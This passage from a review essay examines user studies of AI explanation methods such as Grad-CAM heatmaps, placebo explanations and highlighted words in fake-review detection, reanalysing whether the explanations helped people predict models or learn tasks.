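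- **Leaves.** The model sorted leaves into two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. The researchers expected online workers to know little botany and didn't control for prior knowledge.
- **Foxes.** The model confused kit foxes with red foxes in half of the images, which came from the large image collection ImageNet.

The score for an explanation method is a ratio:

*Utility-K* = P(ψ<sup>(*K*)</sup>(*x*) = *f*(*x*)) / P(ψ<sup>(0)</sup>(*x*) = *f*(*x*))

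Here *f*(*x*) is the model's output for a new image *x*, and ψ is the participant's prediction of that output. The numerator is the accuracy of people who trained on *K* images with explanations. The denominator is the accuracy of people who trained on the same images without explanations, which is what the zero indicates. A value of 1 means the explanations made no difference. The overall Utility of a method summarizes this ratio across the three rounds.

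On Husky vs. Wolf, three methods significantly beat the baseline: Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the output changes. SmoothGrad builds on Saliency, which marks the pixels where a tiny change would affect the output most. It averages Saliency's results over slightly altered copies of the image to make the heatmap less speckled. On Leaves, the methods that significantly beat the baseline were Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients (another pixel-level method). On the foxes, no method helped.

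Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps fail on the foxes because they show which parts of the image the model used, but not which features of those parts. If a heatmap marks an ear and both species have similar ears, the reader still doesn't know which feature of the ear mattered. Across the tasks, heatmaps helped less when the regions they marked looked alike in the two classes. The usual automatic measures of faithfulness did not predict which heatmaps would help people.

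The control results are weaker than the paper suggests. It concludes that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the control group's Utility supports this only on Husky vs. Wolf (0.95) and the foxes (0.94), not on Leaves (1.02). It is safer to conclude that an uninformative heatmap did not help, which is enough to rule out extra attention as the source of Grad-CAM's advantage.

### The scores round by round

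Every group took three tests, so the difference-of-gains formula applies directly. The table shows accuracy in percent after each round, the gain from the first round to the last in percentage points, and that gain minus the baseline group's gain.

| Task and group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Gain | Minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky vs. Wolf: baseline | 55.7 | 66.2 | 62.9 | 7.2 | |
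| Husky vs. Wolf: control | 53.3 | 61.0 | 61.4 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| Husky vs. Wolf: Grad-CAM | 77.6 | 85.7 | 84.1 | 6.5 | −0.7 |
| Husky vs. Wolf: Saliency | 53.9 | 69.6 | 73.3 | 19.4 | 12.2 |
| Leaves: baseline | 70.1 | 76.8 | 78.6 | 8.5 | |
| Leaves: control | 72.0 | 78.0 | 80.2 | 8.2 | −0.3 |
| Leaves: Grad-CAM | 81.9 | 83.5 | 82.4 | 0.5 | −8.0 |
| Leaves: Saliency | 83.2 | 88.7 | 82.4 | −0.8 | −9.3 |

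Grad-CAM's Utility on Husky vs. Wolf was 1.34, the highest score in the study, yet by the formula its heatmaps added nothing, since the Grad-CAM group gained no more than the baseline group. The formula misses the effect because the first test came after five training images, and by then the Grad-CAM group was already 21.9 points ahead. Grad-CAM marks large patches, and a large patch over the snow is easy to understand. People apparently understood the heatmaps within five images, and both groups then improved at about the same rate, so there is no sign that people became better at reading Grad-CAM.

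A test before any training would have detected this. Without one, we can assume that participants would have started at about 50%, since they had two options and the images were balanced. The Grad-CAM group would then have gained 34.1 percentage points by the end and the baseline group 12.9, a difference of 21.2.

By contrast, the Saliency group on the same images started slightly behind the baseline and finished 10.4 points ahead, as we would expect if readers were becoming more skilled. Saliency scatters its marks across many small spots, and Colin and colleagues note that its heatmaps look noisy when the model relies on something as coarse as a background. A reader might need ten or fifteen examples to see that the spots fall mostly on the snow. Utility-K rose from 0.97 to 1.05 and then 1.17, but the overall Utility of 1.06 makes Saliency look barely useful. For someone who will use a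 model for months, the final 1.17 may be more relevant than the average.

On Leaves, the Grad-CAM group's lead over the baseline group shrank from 11.8 points after the first round to 3.8 after the third, because the baseline group improved while the Grad-CAM group stayed near 82%. This suggests that the heatmaps helped people learn early what others could work out more slowly from the images and the model's outputs alone. Around 82% may also have been as high as most people could get on these images.

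Colin and colleagues suggest that people took longer to benefit from Grad-CAM and Occlusion on Leaves because these methods are too coarse to pick out the veins and edges that the model used. The scores don't support this for Grad-CAM, whose group was within 1.3 points of the best group after the first round.

Saliency's 12.2-point difference in gains could be noise. Each score comes from about 30 people and 7 images, or some 210 answers. If the answers were independent, a score of 65% would have a standard error of about 3.3 points. A difference in gains combines four scores, so its standard error would be about 6.6 points. Saliency's difference would then be just under two standard errors from zero, and it stands out partly because it is the largest of six. The same calculation on the fox images, where no method helped, gives differences just as large, from −12.2 points for the control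 to +12.6 for one of the heatmap methods.

The evidence for the pattern on Leaves is slightly stronger. All six heatmap groups gained less than the baseline, but they share that baseline, so an unusually large gain in the baseline group by chance could produce the whole pattern. The control group makes this less likely, because it consisted of different people who also had no information about the model, and it gained almost exactly as much as the baseline. On average the two uninformed groups gained about 8 points and the six informed groups about 2, a difference that is again just under two standard errors. Grad-CAM's early lead on Husky vs. Wolf, by contrast, is nearly five standard errors from zero. The study is good evidence that some heatmaps help people predict a model, but only suggestive evidence about how their value changes with practice.

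Colin and colleagues collected data from 1,150 people and analyzed 723. Before the main experiment, everyone practiced using heatmaps to predict a model's output on pictures of cats, and the researchers excluded anyone who made a mistake on the practice test. The people who remained could already read a simple heatmap, so the study probably understates how much a complete beginner has to learn.

### New studies with the same designs

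Since 2025, researchers have mostly applied these designs to new models instead of rerunning the original experiments, so the figures above still come from the original reports. The closest to a retest is Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which adapted Hase and Bansal's before-and-after design to written rationales. The 28 participants saw a yes-or-no question with the answer from GPT-4, a language model from 2023, and predicted how it would answer a related question, first without its rationale and then with it.

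Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The order was fixed again, so seeing the questions a second time could account for all of the gain in accuracy and some of the gain in confidence. The change in accuracy depended on how the researchers had altered the question. Accuracy rose most, by 6 points, when they added background facts, and fell by 2 points on questions written by GPT-3.5, an older model.

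Participants' notes help explain the small gain. Participants did well when the rationale stated a criterion they could apply to the new question, but sometimes a plausible detail led them to abandon a correct prediction. One participant reasoned that because the rationale compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth describe such rationales as persuasive but not diagnostic, which is similar to the overfitting that Chandrasekaran and colleagues had noticed in themselves.

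*Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) describes a task related to failure prediction, in which 17 people judged a model's answers to questions about documents. They correctly identified 88% of the right answers and 91% of the wrong ones. Their task was easier than the one in 2018, where workers reached about 76% with feedback. The 2018 study hid the model's answer because workers could have checked it against the photograph, while the 2026 study showed people the answers along with the explanations. The 2026 figures compare right answers with wrong ones, so they don't show how well people would have done without the explanations.

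Researchers still use the design from Colin and colleagues. In *VisionLogic* (2025), participants trained on images with explanations and the model's predictions, then predicted its output from images alone, while a control group trained without explanations. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) also assigned people to separate groups to compare heatmaps of different accuracy. *ConSim* (2025) keeps the learning and test phases but has a language model make the predictions, although *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can bypass the explanations.

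### Predicting a model and deciding with it

Predicting the bank's model is useful to a loan officer only if it helps her make good decisions. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether results from a prediction task carry over to a decision task. They call prediction a proxy task, meaning a convenient stand-in for the work people would really do with an AI.

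Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals, and the question was whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI with 75% accuracy gave one of two kinds of explanation. Inductive explanations showed four other meals the AI considered similar and left people to draw their own conclusion. Deductive explanations listed the main ingredients the AI recognized. Participants who received explanations saw each kind half of the time, and the researchers varied which came first.

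In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and an inductive or deductive explanation, and predicted the AI's decision. They were right 64% of the time with either kind. When the AI's explanation was wrong, accuracy was 40% with inductive explanations and 41% with deductive ones. Judging by this experiment, a designer's choice between the two kinds doesn't affect performance.

In the decision task, 102 other people judged the meals themselves. They scored 46% without AI, 68% with its recommendations, and 74% with recommendations and explanations. The two kinds of explanation again did equally well overall, but when the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 63% of the time with inductive explanations and only 48% with deductive ones. The proxy task had not shown this difference, which matters a great deal for appropriate reliance.

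Participants' preferences reversed between the two tasks. In the proxy task, 62% said they would prefer the AI with inductive explanations. In the decision task, 63% preferred the AI with deductive explanations, which left them worse at catching its errors.

Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is effort. People have to read an explanation to predict an AI from it, but when making a decision they can skip it and accept the AI's recommendation. Participants in the proxy task found deductive explanations more demanding than inductive ones, so people making decisions may have ignored the deductive ones and trusted the AI instead. In a small follow-up consistent with this account, eleven people did the decision task while thinking aloud, which presumably made them consider the explanations more carefully. Eight of them preferred the inductive explanations, as people had in the proxy task.

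If this is right, prediction experiments could also make reader skill seem to grow faster than it does in ordinary use. Participants practice reading explanations on every trial, while a loan officer with a queue of applications may hardly practice at all. Buçinca and colleagues didn't measure changes over time, so this is a guess.

Their proxy task had a weakness that Hase and Bansal's balancing would have removed. Participants knew the true answer, and the AI was right 75% of the time, so anyone who always predicted the true answer would have scored 75%. Participants were also shown an explanation, yet their average score was 11 points lower. A balanced proxy task might have been more sensitive to differences between the explanations. The study also compared only two kinds of explanation and used a simulated AI, so it can't establish that prediction tasks are always misleading. However,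 its main results were significant again when Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same setup.

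## Experiments that vary how faithful the explanation is

Colin and colleagues compared heatmaps from six methods that differed in coarseness and clutter as well as in faithfulness, so any of these differences could explain why some heatmaps helped more than others. To isolate faithfulness, researchers have to vary it without changing anything else about the explanation. That is hard with a real model because nobody knows exactly what produced its output.

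In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Gregor Baer and three colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology avoided this problem by inventing an AI and writing its rule. They review three earlier experiments that compared right explanations with deliberately wrong ones. One found that wrong explanations left people worse at the task even when they no longer had the AI's help. But all three measured how well people did a task with the AI's help, which also depends on how much they trust it. Baer and colleagues instead used forward simulation and set faithfulness at four levels.

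### Curves with a known rule

The 200 participants looked at jagged curves and predicted whether the AI would put each one in Class A or Class B. Each curve began as a 200-point random walk, a line that wanders up and down in small random steps. The researchers then added a 30-point-wide peak (for Class A) or dip (for Class B) at a random place. The random walk already had peaks and dips about as large, so it was hard to tell from the curve alone which one determined the class. The simulated AI always classified the curves correctly.

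A heatmap on each curve marked the part that the AI had supposedly used. For one group of participants, the marked region matched the added peak or dip. For the other three groups, the researchers slid the region left or right until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the peak or dip. At 55%, the heatmap was off by 13 or 14 of the curve's 200 points. The heatmaps looked alike in every group because they all had the same kind of noise and smoothing.

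Each person made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without. Each phase had equal numbers of curves from the two classes, so guessing would give a score of 50%.

The heatmaps stayed on the screen during the test. Hase and Bansal had warned that this can reveal the answer, but these heatmaps couldn't, because they showed where to look but not whether there was a peak or a dip. Participants had to examine the curve under the red area, and they had to have learned from the feedback what to look for. The test therefore measured reader skill more directly than one without heatmaps would have.

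### Accuracy at the four levels

The table shows the test results. Its last three columns show what people wrote after the test, when the researchers asked what pattern the AI used.

| Overlap | People | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Right rule | Wrong rule | No rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0 | 23.7 | 14 | 31 | 6 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5 | 17.9 | 17 | 25 | 9 |
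| 70% | 50 | 54.4 | 13.1 | 4 | 37 | 9 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5 | 12.5 | 2 | 33 | 13 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. The 85% group scored about 7 points lower, with a 95% interval from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher. The researchers had wanted to be able to rule out a drop of ten points, or two extra errors in 20 trials, but the interval includes both a drop that large and no drop at all.

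Lowering the overlap from 85% to 70% led to a significant drop of 8.1 points. Lowering it from 70% to 55% led to a drop of only 1.9 points, and this time the data did rule out a drop of ten points. Baer and colleagues think this points to a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% overlap, below which further losses of faithfulness make no difference.

However, a steady decline would produce the same pattern once scores reached chance. The 70% group scored only 4.4 points above chance, so scores could not fall much further. If the next step had lowered them by another 7 or 8 points, the 55% group would have scored below 50%, which is unlikely unless people systematically pick the wrong class. An easier task, on which all four groups scored well above chance, would be a better test for a threshold.

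Despite the low scores in the 70% and 55% groups, their heatmaps still held some information about the AI. Someone who knew the rule, and knew that the heatmap could be off by up to 14 points, could have searched a little to either side of the red area, as Guo and colleagues' ideal reader would. But participants didn't know that the heatmaps were off target, and the feedback gave them only the class, so the shifted heatmaps made it much harder to learn what to look for.

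The scores can't show whether people failed to learn the rule or failed to apply it, because each group's heatmaps had the same overlap in training as in the test. The written answers help a little. At 70% and 55% overlap, almost nobody stated the right rule, so most people probably never learned it. At 85%, 17 people stated it, but only 8 of them scored 80% or higher on the test, compared with 12 of the 14 who stated it at 100%. Perhaps people could still discover the rule from slightly shifted heatmaps but had more trouble using it. The numbers are small, though, and the researchers may have counted some answers as right just for mentioning "peaks". Training people on accurate heatmaps and then testing them on shifted ones would better separate learning the rule from applying it.

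### Who learned from faithful heatmaps

The 69% average for the 100% group is misleading because the scores formed two clusters, one near chance and one far above it. Of the 51 participants, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, which someone guessing would do about six times in a thousand. Given the group's average, the other 28 can't have averaged more than 60%. If the 23 high scorers averaged 90%, the rest would have averaged 52%. More than half of the people who saw perfectly faithful heatmaps therefore learned little or nothing from them.

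At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%, and the standard deviations of the scores were only slightly higher than the 11.2 points that guessing on 20 curves would give. So fewer people succeeded at all as the heatmaps became less faithful.

Baer and colleagues can't explain why so many people in the 100% group failed. Some may not have understood what a heatmap was for, since six described only the highlighted areas and didn't mention the curve. Others may not have tried hard. The study was online, participants received £3 and typically finished in about 12 minutes, and the researchers say they can't rule out careless answers.

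To show when the learning happened, the researchers tracked each group's average accuracy over all training trials so far. The 100% group's average was clearly above chance by trial 7 and stayed there. The other three groups' averages never clearly differed from chance, although the 85% group's rose slightly toward the end.

A running average is slow to show learning because it includes the early guesses. The 85% group later scored 62.5% on the test, about five standard errors above chance, so some of its members had learned something. They probably learned it later than people with accurate heatmaps. The group averages also can't show whether individuals improved gradually or went from guessing to knowing within a trial or two.

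These results partly support the view that scores rise because explanations reveal how a model works. People learned to predict the AI well only when the heatmaps were accurate or nearly accurate. Practice and surface cues cannot explain the differences between the groups, because all four had the same amount of practice and feedback, and their heatmaps looked alike.

The results also partly support the view that scores depend on what readers learn to do. Everyone in the 100% group had equally faithful heatmaps, but only a minority became very good at using them. If average accuracy in such a group rose over time, it could be because more people had learned to read the heatmaps, even though the heatmaps' faithfulness hadn't changed.

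### Predicting without stating the rule

Among the 23 high scorers in the 100% group, 12 stated the right rule, 9 stated a wrong one and 2 gave none, so nearly half of the people who could predict the AI well couldn't correctly state its rule.

The nine wrong answers may come partly from the difficulty of describing a shape on an abstract curve. People may also have found a habit that worked. Someone who judged by whether the line was mostly high or low under the red area might often be right without noticing that the AI responded to peaks and dips. Baer and colleagues say that one question at the end of a study can't distinguish between these possibilities, and suggest interviewing people or having them think aloud.

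A counterfactual simulation test might also help distinguish people who know the rule from people who rely on height, which the forward simulation score doesn't do. Researchers could raise the whole marked section of a curve without changing its shape and ask participants whether the AI's answer would change. People who knew the rule would say no, while people who relied on height might say yes.

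At the lower levels of overlap, some answers labeled "wrong rule" accurately described what the heatmap showed. A shifted heatmap partly covered ordinary stretches of the random walk, which could mislead a careful reader into concluding that the AI looked at trends.

### When self-ratings tracked performance

Participants also rated five statements about the explanations. In the 100% group, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 70% group 40% agreed, and in the 55% group 37% did, even though hardly anyone in either group could predict what the AI would do.

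Ratings rose with performance only when the heatmaps were fully faithful. In the 100% group, the correlations between the five ratings and test accuracy ranged from 0.28 to 0.43, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the other groups, most correlations were close to zero.

For the 70% and 55% groups, this is weak evidence of how well people know their own abilities. Most of them were guessing, so the differences between their scores were largely luck, and no rating could have tracked those differences. The 85% group is more informative because its scores varied much more than guessing would produce. Some people in that group really were better than others, but most of the ratings didn't reflect this. Slightly unfaithful heatmaps may make it harder for people to judge how much they have understood.

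Baer and colleagues also split the 100% group at 80% accuracy. Ratings had a weak to moderate relationship with accuracy among the high scorers and almost none among the rest. Luck could again explain much of this difference, because most of the low scorers were probably guessing too.

### Placebo explanations in chess and pensions

Every participant in the heatmap experiment got an explanation that contained some information, so the experiment had no placebo group. The idea of placebo explanations comes from a 1978 psychology experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues. As Mohseni and colleagues describe it, people in that experiment were more willing to grant a request that came with a reason, even a meaningless one. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019) applied the idea to AI and describes itself as the first user study to do so. In its small test of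 a nutrition app, placebo explanations raised trust about as much as real ones.

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compares no explanations, placebo explanations and informative ones (called "actionable" in the paper). The researchers taught online workers two chess tactics, the fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once, and the pin, in which a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. The workers had up to ten practice puzzles, and when they made a wrong move, an AI agent recommended the right one. The placebo group also read empty remarks such as "This move is the most advantageous," while the informative group read remarks such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Everyone then had up to five test puzzles without the agent.

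The score for each puzzle combined speed and accuracy:

score = 1 / √(moves × seconds)

The informative group's average test score was 0.129, and the placebo group's was 0.102. Each puzzle needed two moves, so these are the scores for solving one without mistakes in 30 seconds and 48 seconds, respectively.

| Group | Practice | Test | Change reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.119 | 0.110 | −7.3% |
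| Placebo | 0.130 | 0.102 | −21.3% |
| Informative | 0.126 | 0.129 | +2.2% |

On the test, the informative group did significantly better than the placebo group, but not significantly better than the group with no explanations.

People had the agent's recommendations during practice but not during the test, so a drop was to be expected, and the fall in two of the groups doesn't mean that they got worse at chess. The informative group had apparently learned enough to make up for losing the recommendations. In the same researchers' Social Security study, described earlier, all three groups improved between practice and test. People in that study saw the right answer and any explanation only after they had chosen, so they didn't lose any help with their choices when the test began.

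Shymanski and colleagues have weak evidence for their suggestion that the chess placebos gave people false confidence and could do more harm than good. The placebo group's score fell sharply from practice to test partly because its practice score was unusually high, and its test score was not significantly worse than that of the group with no explanations. In the Social Security study, they tested directly whether placebos made a difference, and the average errors of the placebo group and the group with no explanations were equivalent to within half a year.

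The chess results also depend heavily on which attempts the researchers counted. They excluded attempts that were unfinished, took more than five minutes or included more than ten mistakes. This removed 3% of practice attempts but 44% of test attempts, leaving 208 test attempts from only 70 people. They removed a similar share from each group, so the filter doesn't obviously favor one kind of explanation. But many of the excluded attempts were failures, which are relevant to whether people had learned anything.

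The two studies don't share data. The chess players came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and the Social Security participants from Prolific, another recruitment site, and the Social Security paper describes the chess study as earlier work. But the studies aren't fully independent, because the same three researchers ran both with similar designs and questions.

### Satisfaction and performance

Shymanski and colleagues expected people in both studies to be happier with placebo explanations than with none, but found this in neither. In the chess study, satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three groups, and the small differences favored having no explanations. The researchers suspect that the explanations were annoying, because the rest of the screen blurred briefly whenever one appeared.

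They also expected people to be as satisfied with placebos as with informative explanations, and took the lack of a significant difference in the chess study as support. But with about 30 people in each group, that study could easily have missed a real difference. The Social Security study handled this better by testing whether the two groups' ratings were within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale. Satisfaction with the AI agent narrowly passed this test (*p* = 0.048), but satisfaction with the practice session and ratings of how much the explanations had helped did not. The evidence that people find placebos equally satisfying therefore comes mainly from one of three measures.

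People's satisfaction with the agent also barely correlated with their errors (−0.07), although the informative group made clearly smaller errors than the placebo group. A designer who measured only satisfaction would have had no reason to prefer the informative explanations.

The other two ratings did correlate with performance. People who made smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice session (a correlation of −0.39) and thought the explanations had helped them more (−0.32). But the test screen showed them their error and bonus after every answer, so their ratings may reflect this feedback rather than a sense of how much they had learned. Participants in the heatmap experiment had no feedback during the test, so their ratings are a better measure of self-knowledge.

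### An AI that is never wrong

Like the Social Security study, the chess study measured how well people learned a task rather than a model. Knowing what a fork is helps people solve chess puzzles no matter which program recommends the moves.

The heatmap experiment asked people to predict an AI that was always right, so an accurate heatmap was right about both the AI and the task. With a real model, a heatmap can be right about the model but misleading about the task. If the circuit-board model relies on the serial-number sticker, an inspector who took a faithful heatmap as a lesson about the model would learn to distrust it, but one who took it as a lesson about circuit boards would learn the wrong thing. Baer and colleagues propose varying the AI's accuracy and the explanation's accuracy separately, which would show whether people can distinguish what an explanation tells them about the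 model from what it tells them about the task.

The experiment also had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether the 55% heatmaps were merely unhelpful or drew attention away from the right place. Colin and colleagues' uninformative heatmaps did little harm, but their images gave people more information.

Each participant's heatmaps were also equally faithful throughout. In practice, the same method can be accurate for one input and wrong for the next, and experienced users might learn to spot the bad cases. Participants couldn't learn to do this from heatmaps that all looked alike. Using similar-looking heatmaps helped isolate the effect of faithfulness, but it also means the results don't show how people learn from the length or hedging of a written rationale.

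It is also uncertain whether the results carry over to decisions. Baer and colleagues argue that explanations are unlikely to improve decisions if they can't even help people predict an AI under controlled conditions. But Buçinca and colleagues found that good predictions don't guarantee good decisions.

The sessions were also short, with only 40 curves per participant, and the test gave no feedback to help those who had learned nothing during training. Some of the 28 lower scorers in the 100% group might have needed only another 20 curves, or an instruction to compare the shape under the red area with the AI's answer.

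## Experiments that train readers or take explanations away

An instruction like that changes the reader but not the explanation. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) tried this in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* with the hotel reviews in which the word "Chicago" turned out to be a clue that a review was fake. The set had 1,600 reviews of 20 hotels, half genuine and half fake.

Their main model gives every word a fixed weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. It correctly classified 86.3% of new reviews as genuine or fake. The explanation highlighted the ten words with the most weight, in green if they pointed to a genuine review and in red if they pointed to a fake. The colors came straight from the model's weights, so there is little doubt that they are faithful to the model, although they show only part of its calculation.

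### Training with the highlights still on screen

Lai and colleagues ran three experiments with 480 online workers in each. In the last one, everyone judged whether 20 reviews were fake, with highlights on the screen, but only half of the participants had trained first. The trained half had practiced on ten reviews, guessing whether each was fake before seeing the right answer, the model's prediction and the highlights. Both halves had the same kinds of highlights in the test, so comparing them shows what training adds.

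Training raised people's scores by a little under half a standard deviation and accounted for 4.9% of the variation in scores. Trained people were still right only about 70% of the time, well below the model's accuracy.

The choice of highlights mattered more than training and accounted for 13% of the variation. Participants who saw highlights from BERT, a larger neural network that was right on 90.9% of the reviews, did worse than those who saw highlights from the simpler model, with or without training.

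The trained group may have become better at reading highlights, but studying ten reviews with answers also teaches people about fake reviews. The first experiment helps separate these effects because nobody had highlights during its test. Five groups went through different tutorials and a sixth had no training. Accuracy was around 60% after the tutorials and lower without one, but only two tutorials, ten randomly chosen examples and a page of written guidelines, were significantly better than no training. The tutorial that Lai and colleagues later used in the last experiment was not one of these two. An algorithm had picked its ten examples so that important words would recur.

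This tutorial clearly helped people who had highlights but did not clearly help people who had none, as we would expect if it taught them to read highlights. The evidence is weak, though, because the last experiment compared 240 trained people with 240 untrained ones, while the first compared groups of 80 and could easily have missed an effect of the same size. A single experiment that compared trained and untrained people, with and without highlights, would settle the matter.

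The second experiment gives some reason to doubt that people learned much about the words. Everyone completed a tutorial that combined guidelines and examples, then received one of six levels of help. Highlights in a single color, which showed the important words but not which answer they supported, made no significant difference. Red and green highlights raised accuracy from about 60% to about 70%. Adding the model's prediction, the guidelines and a statement of the model's accuracy did not significantly improve it further.

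Someone who had learned which words suggest a fake could have used the single-color highlights, but most people apparently could not remember enough. With red and green, a reader can see which way the model leans from the balance of the colors, without thinking about the words. That would make color a surface cue, though participants can't have relied on it consistently, because that should have brought them close to the model's 86%.

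People's opinions of the tutorials did not reliably show how well the tutorials worked. In the first experiment, 90% of those given both guidelines and examples called the tutorial useful, a significantly larger share than among those given random examples, but the two groups' test scores did not differ significantly.

### Learning words and learning reasons

Before the experiments, Lai and colleagues asked 16 graduate students to think aloud while they used the tutorials. Of the 12 who saw examples, seven memorized words or matched patterns. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive." All 12 were unsure why the model treated the highlighted words as signs of one kind of review or the other. Some made up reasons to help themselves remember. One student theorized that nobody would take the time to write more than five lines.

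A few did better than this. One student who had not seen the guidelines noticed that a review contained no specific details, which is close to the reason "Chicago" is a clue.

The test could not distinguish between these students because it used reviews of the same 20 hotels as the practice examples, so a memorized word still worked. Lai and colleagues point out that in a review of a New York hotel, "Chicago" might be part of a specific comparison and no longer a sign of a fake. Someone who had memorized the word would then misjudge the review. The tutorial also gave people no chance to learn when to distrust the model, because the model happened to be right on all ten practice reviews.

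Much of the guidelines' advice was about style. They told people that fake reviews contain more superlatives, verbs and emotional language, and fewer concrete details about the hotel. Participants read the guidelines for as little as 30 seconds and then identified fake reviews significantly better than people without training. The improvement was small, but it is direct evidence that people can learn to sort texts partly by how they are written.

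The loan officer who learns to distrust hedged rationales is learning to use a cue in the text, as Lai and colleagues' participants did. She has the advantages of months of practice and needing only one cue. But nobody tells her to look for hedging, whereas the guidelines and highlights pointed participants to the relevant features. The fake reviews also stayed the same between training and test, while an update can change how a language model writes. The tutorials make it plausible that readers of explanations pick up stylistic cues, but they don't show how often readers do so unprompted.

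Practice with explanations can affect later tasks too. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) measures people's comprehension by their accuracy on new cases after they study examples and rules learned by a computer. For some pairs of tasks, explanations during the first task improved comprehension of the second. In a within-participant study, such an effect would carry over from one condition to the next.

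### Removing the help partway through

Lai and colleagues' first experiment was a withdrawal test, since people trained with highlights and then worked without them. *Benefits of Machine Learning Explanations* (2025) tracked people trial by trial through a similar withdrawal. Its 458 participants predicted the next symbol in a fixed sequence with some noise. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's predictions, and some saw predictions with explanations. After 40 of the 80 trials, the researchers took the help away.

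People who saw explanations learned faster than people who saw only predictions or had no AI, and they recovered better when the help was taken away. The explanations made much less difference on harder tasks.

Rising scores over the first 40 trials could have meant that people were learning the sequence, or only that they were getting better at using the help. They had no help after trial 40, so any advantage that remained had to come from something they had learned.

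Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024), in *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, found no such advantage. They asked 1,200 people to tell apart three species of wild bee in 30 photographs, the first ten alone, the next ten with help from an image-recognition model, and the last ten alone again. One of the six groups saw only the model's prediction, and another saw the prediction with the model's confidence. The other four saw the prediction and an explanation, which either marked visual features as relevant or irrelevant, or showed three similar photographs from the model's training data.

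In every group, accuracy rose with the model's help, then returned to about its starting level. Explanations made no noticeable difference at either stage. With about 200 people in each group, the study would probably have detected a substantial gain. But no group worked alone throughout, so the study can't show whether people would have learned more by practicing without the model.

Some of the explanations made people follow the model's errors more often while the explanations were on the screen, but did not measurably improve their knowledge of bees. When the model was wrong, people who saw only its prediction gave the same wrong answer 47% of the time, or 52% if they also saw its confidence. Among people who saw similar photographs, the figures were 63% and 69%, depending on how the researchers had chosen the photographs.

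### Do wrong explanations do lasting damage?

*Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) used the same three stages to study incorrect explanations. Its 160 participants classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. They classified six buildings alone, then twelve with whatever help their group received, then six more alone. The language model GPT-4o supplied both the advice and the explanations, and the researchers made sure the advice was always correct. Correct explanations described features of the right style, while incorrect ones justified the right answer with features of a different style.

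The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each stage. The scores before help follow from the gains that the researchers report.

| Group | Before | With help | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 54.2 | 60.8 | 51.3 | −2.9 |
| Advice only | 51.7 | 87.9 | 65.4 | 13.8 |
| Advice and correct explanations | 58.8 | 92.5 | 72.5 | 13.7 |
| Advice and incorrect explanations | 52.1 | 86.0 | 63.3 | 11.2 |

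The paper's results don't establish the claim in its abstract that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task afterwards. In the final test, people who had read incorrect explanations scored 9.2 points lower than people who had read correct ones, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.085), and the results section concludes that the data do not support the hypothesis. An earlier preprint, from 2024, counted the same figure as support.

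The two groups were already 6.7 points apart before anyone received help, which accounts for most of that difference. Their gains differ by only 2.5 points. Each person classified six buildings in each test, and chance could easily produce a difference that small. Real damage of several points could also have gone undetected.

Correct explanations don't seem to have taught people anything extra either. People who saw the advice alone gained just as much.

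Spitzer and colleagues also measure how far each group's score fell when the help ended. It fell slightly further after incorrect explanations than after correct ones, which they interpret as poorer retention. But as in the chess study, we would expect scores to fall once people lost the advice. The group without AI had no help to lose, and its score still fell by 9.6 points, perhaps because the last six buildings were harder or people were tired.

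Better evidence of harm comes from what participants wrote at the end, when they described each style in their own words. A language model scored the descriptions for correctness, and its scores agreed well with those of two human raters. People who had read incorrect explanations averaged 54.6%, significantly below the 62.4% of people who had seen only the advice. People who had read correct explanations averaged 60.0% and people who had no AI averaged 57.2%, neither significantly different from 54.6%.

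Incorrect explanations may therefore have damaged people's reasons more than their answers. In Baer and colleagues' heatmap experiment, inaccurate explanations left most people unable to predict the AI at all, but the curves alone gave people little information. The participants here could learn from the photographs and the correct advice, and apparently did so while picking up some wrong ideas about why a building was Georgian. A test that counted only right answers would not have detected those wrong ideas.

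### Why some people learned and others didn't

The bee and building experiments differ most obviously in the quality of the advice. The advice about buildings was always right, so it worked as feedback, and each participant in effect saw twelve labeled examples. The bee model made mistakes, and for half of the photographs it had given the true species a probability below 80%. Chiaburu and colleagues don't describe telling participants the right answers, so people couldn't reliably tell good labels from bad ones. Lai and colleagues, whose tutorials did improve unaided performance, gave the right answer after every practice example.

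Participants may also have had less left to learn about the bees, because they could look at a labeled picture of each species at any time, even during the first ten photographs. If an explanation drew attention to a bee's fuzzy orange thorax, they could already have seen it in the reference picture.

A difference in effort is another possible explanation. Participants in the bee study earned $0.06 per set of images, and Chiaburu and colleagues suggest they may have been tired by the last ten. Participants in the building study earned £2.25 plus a small bonus for each correct answer.

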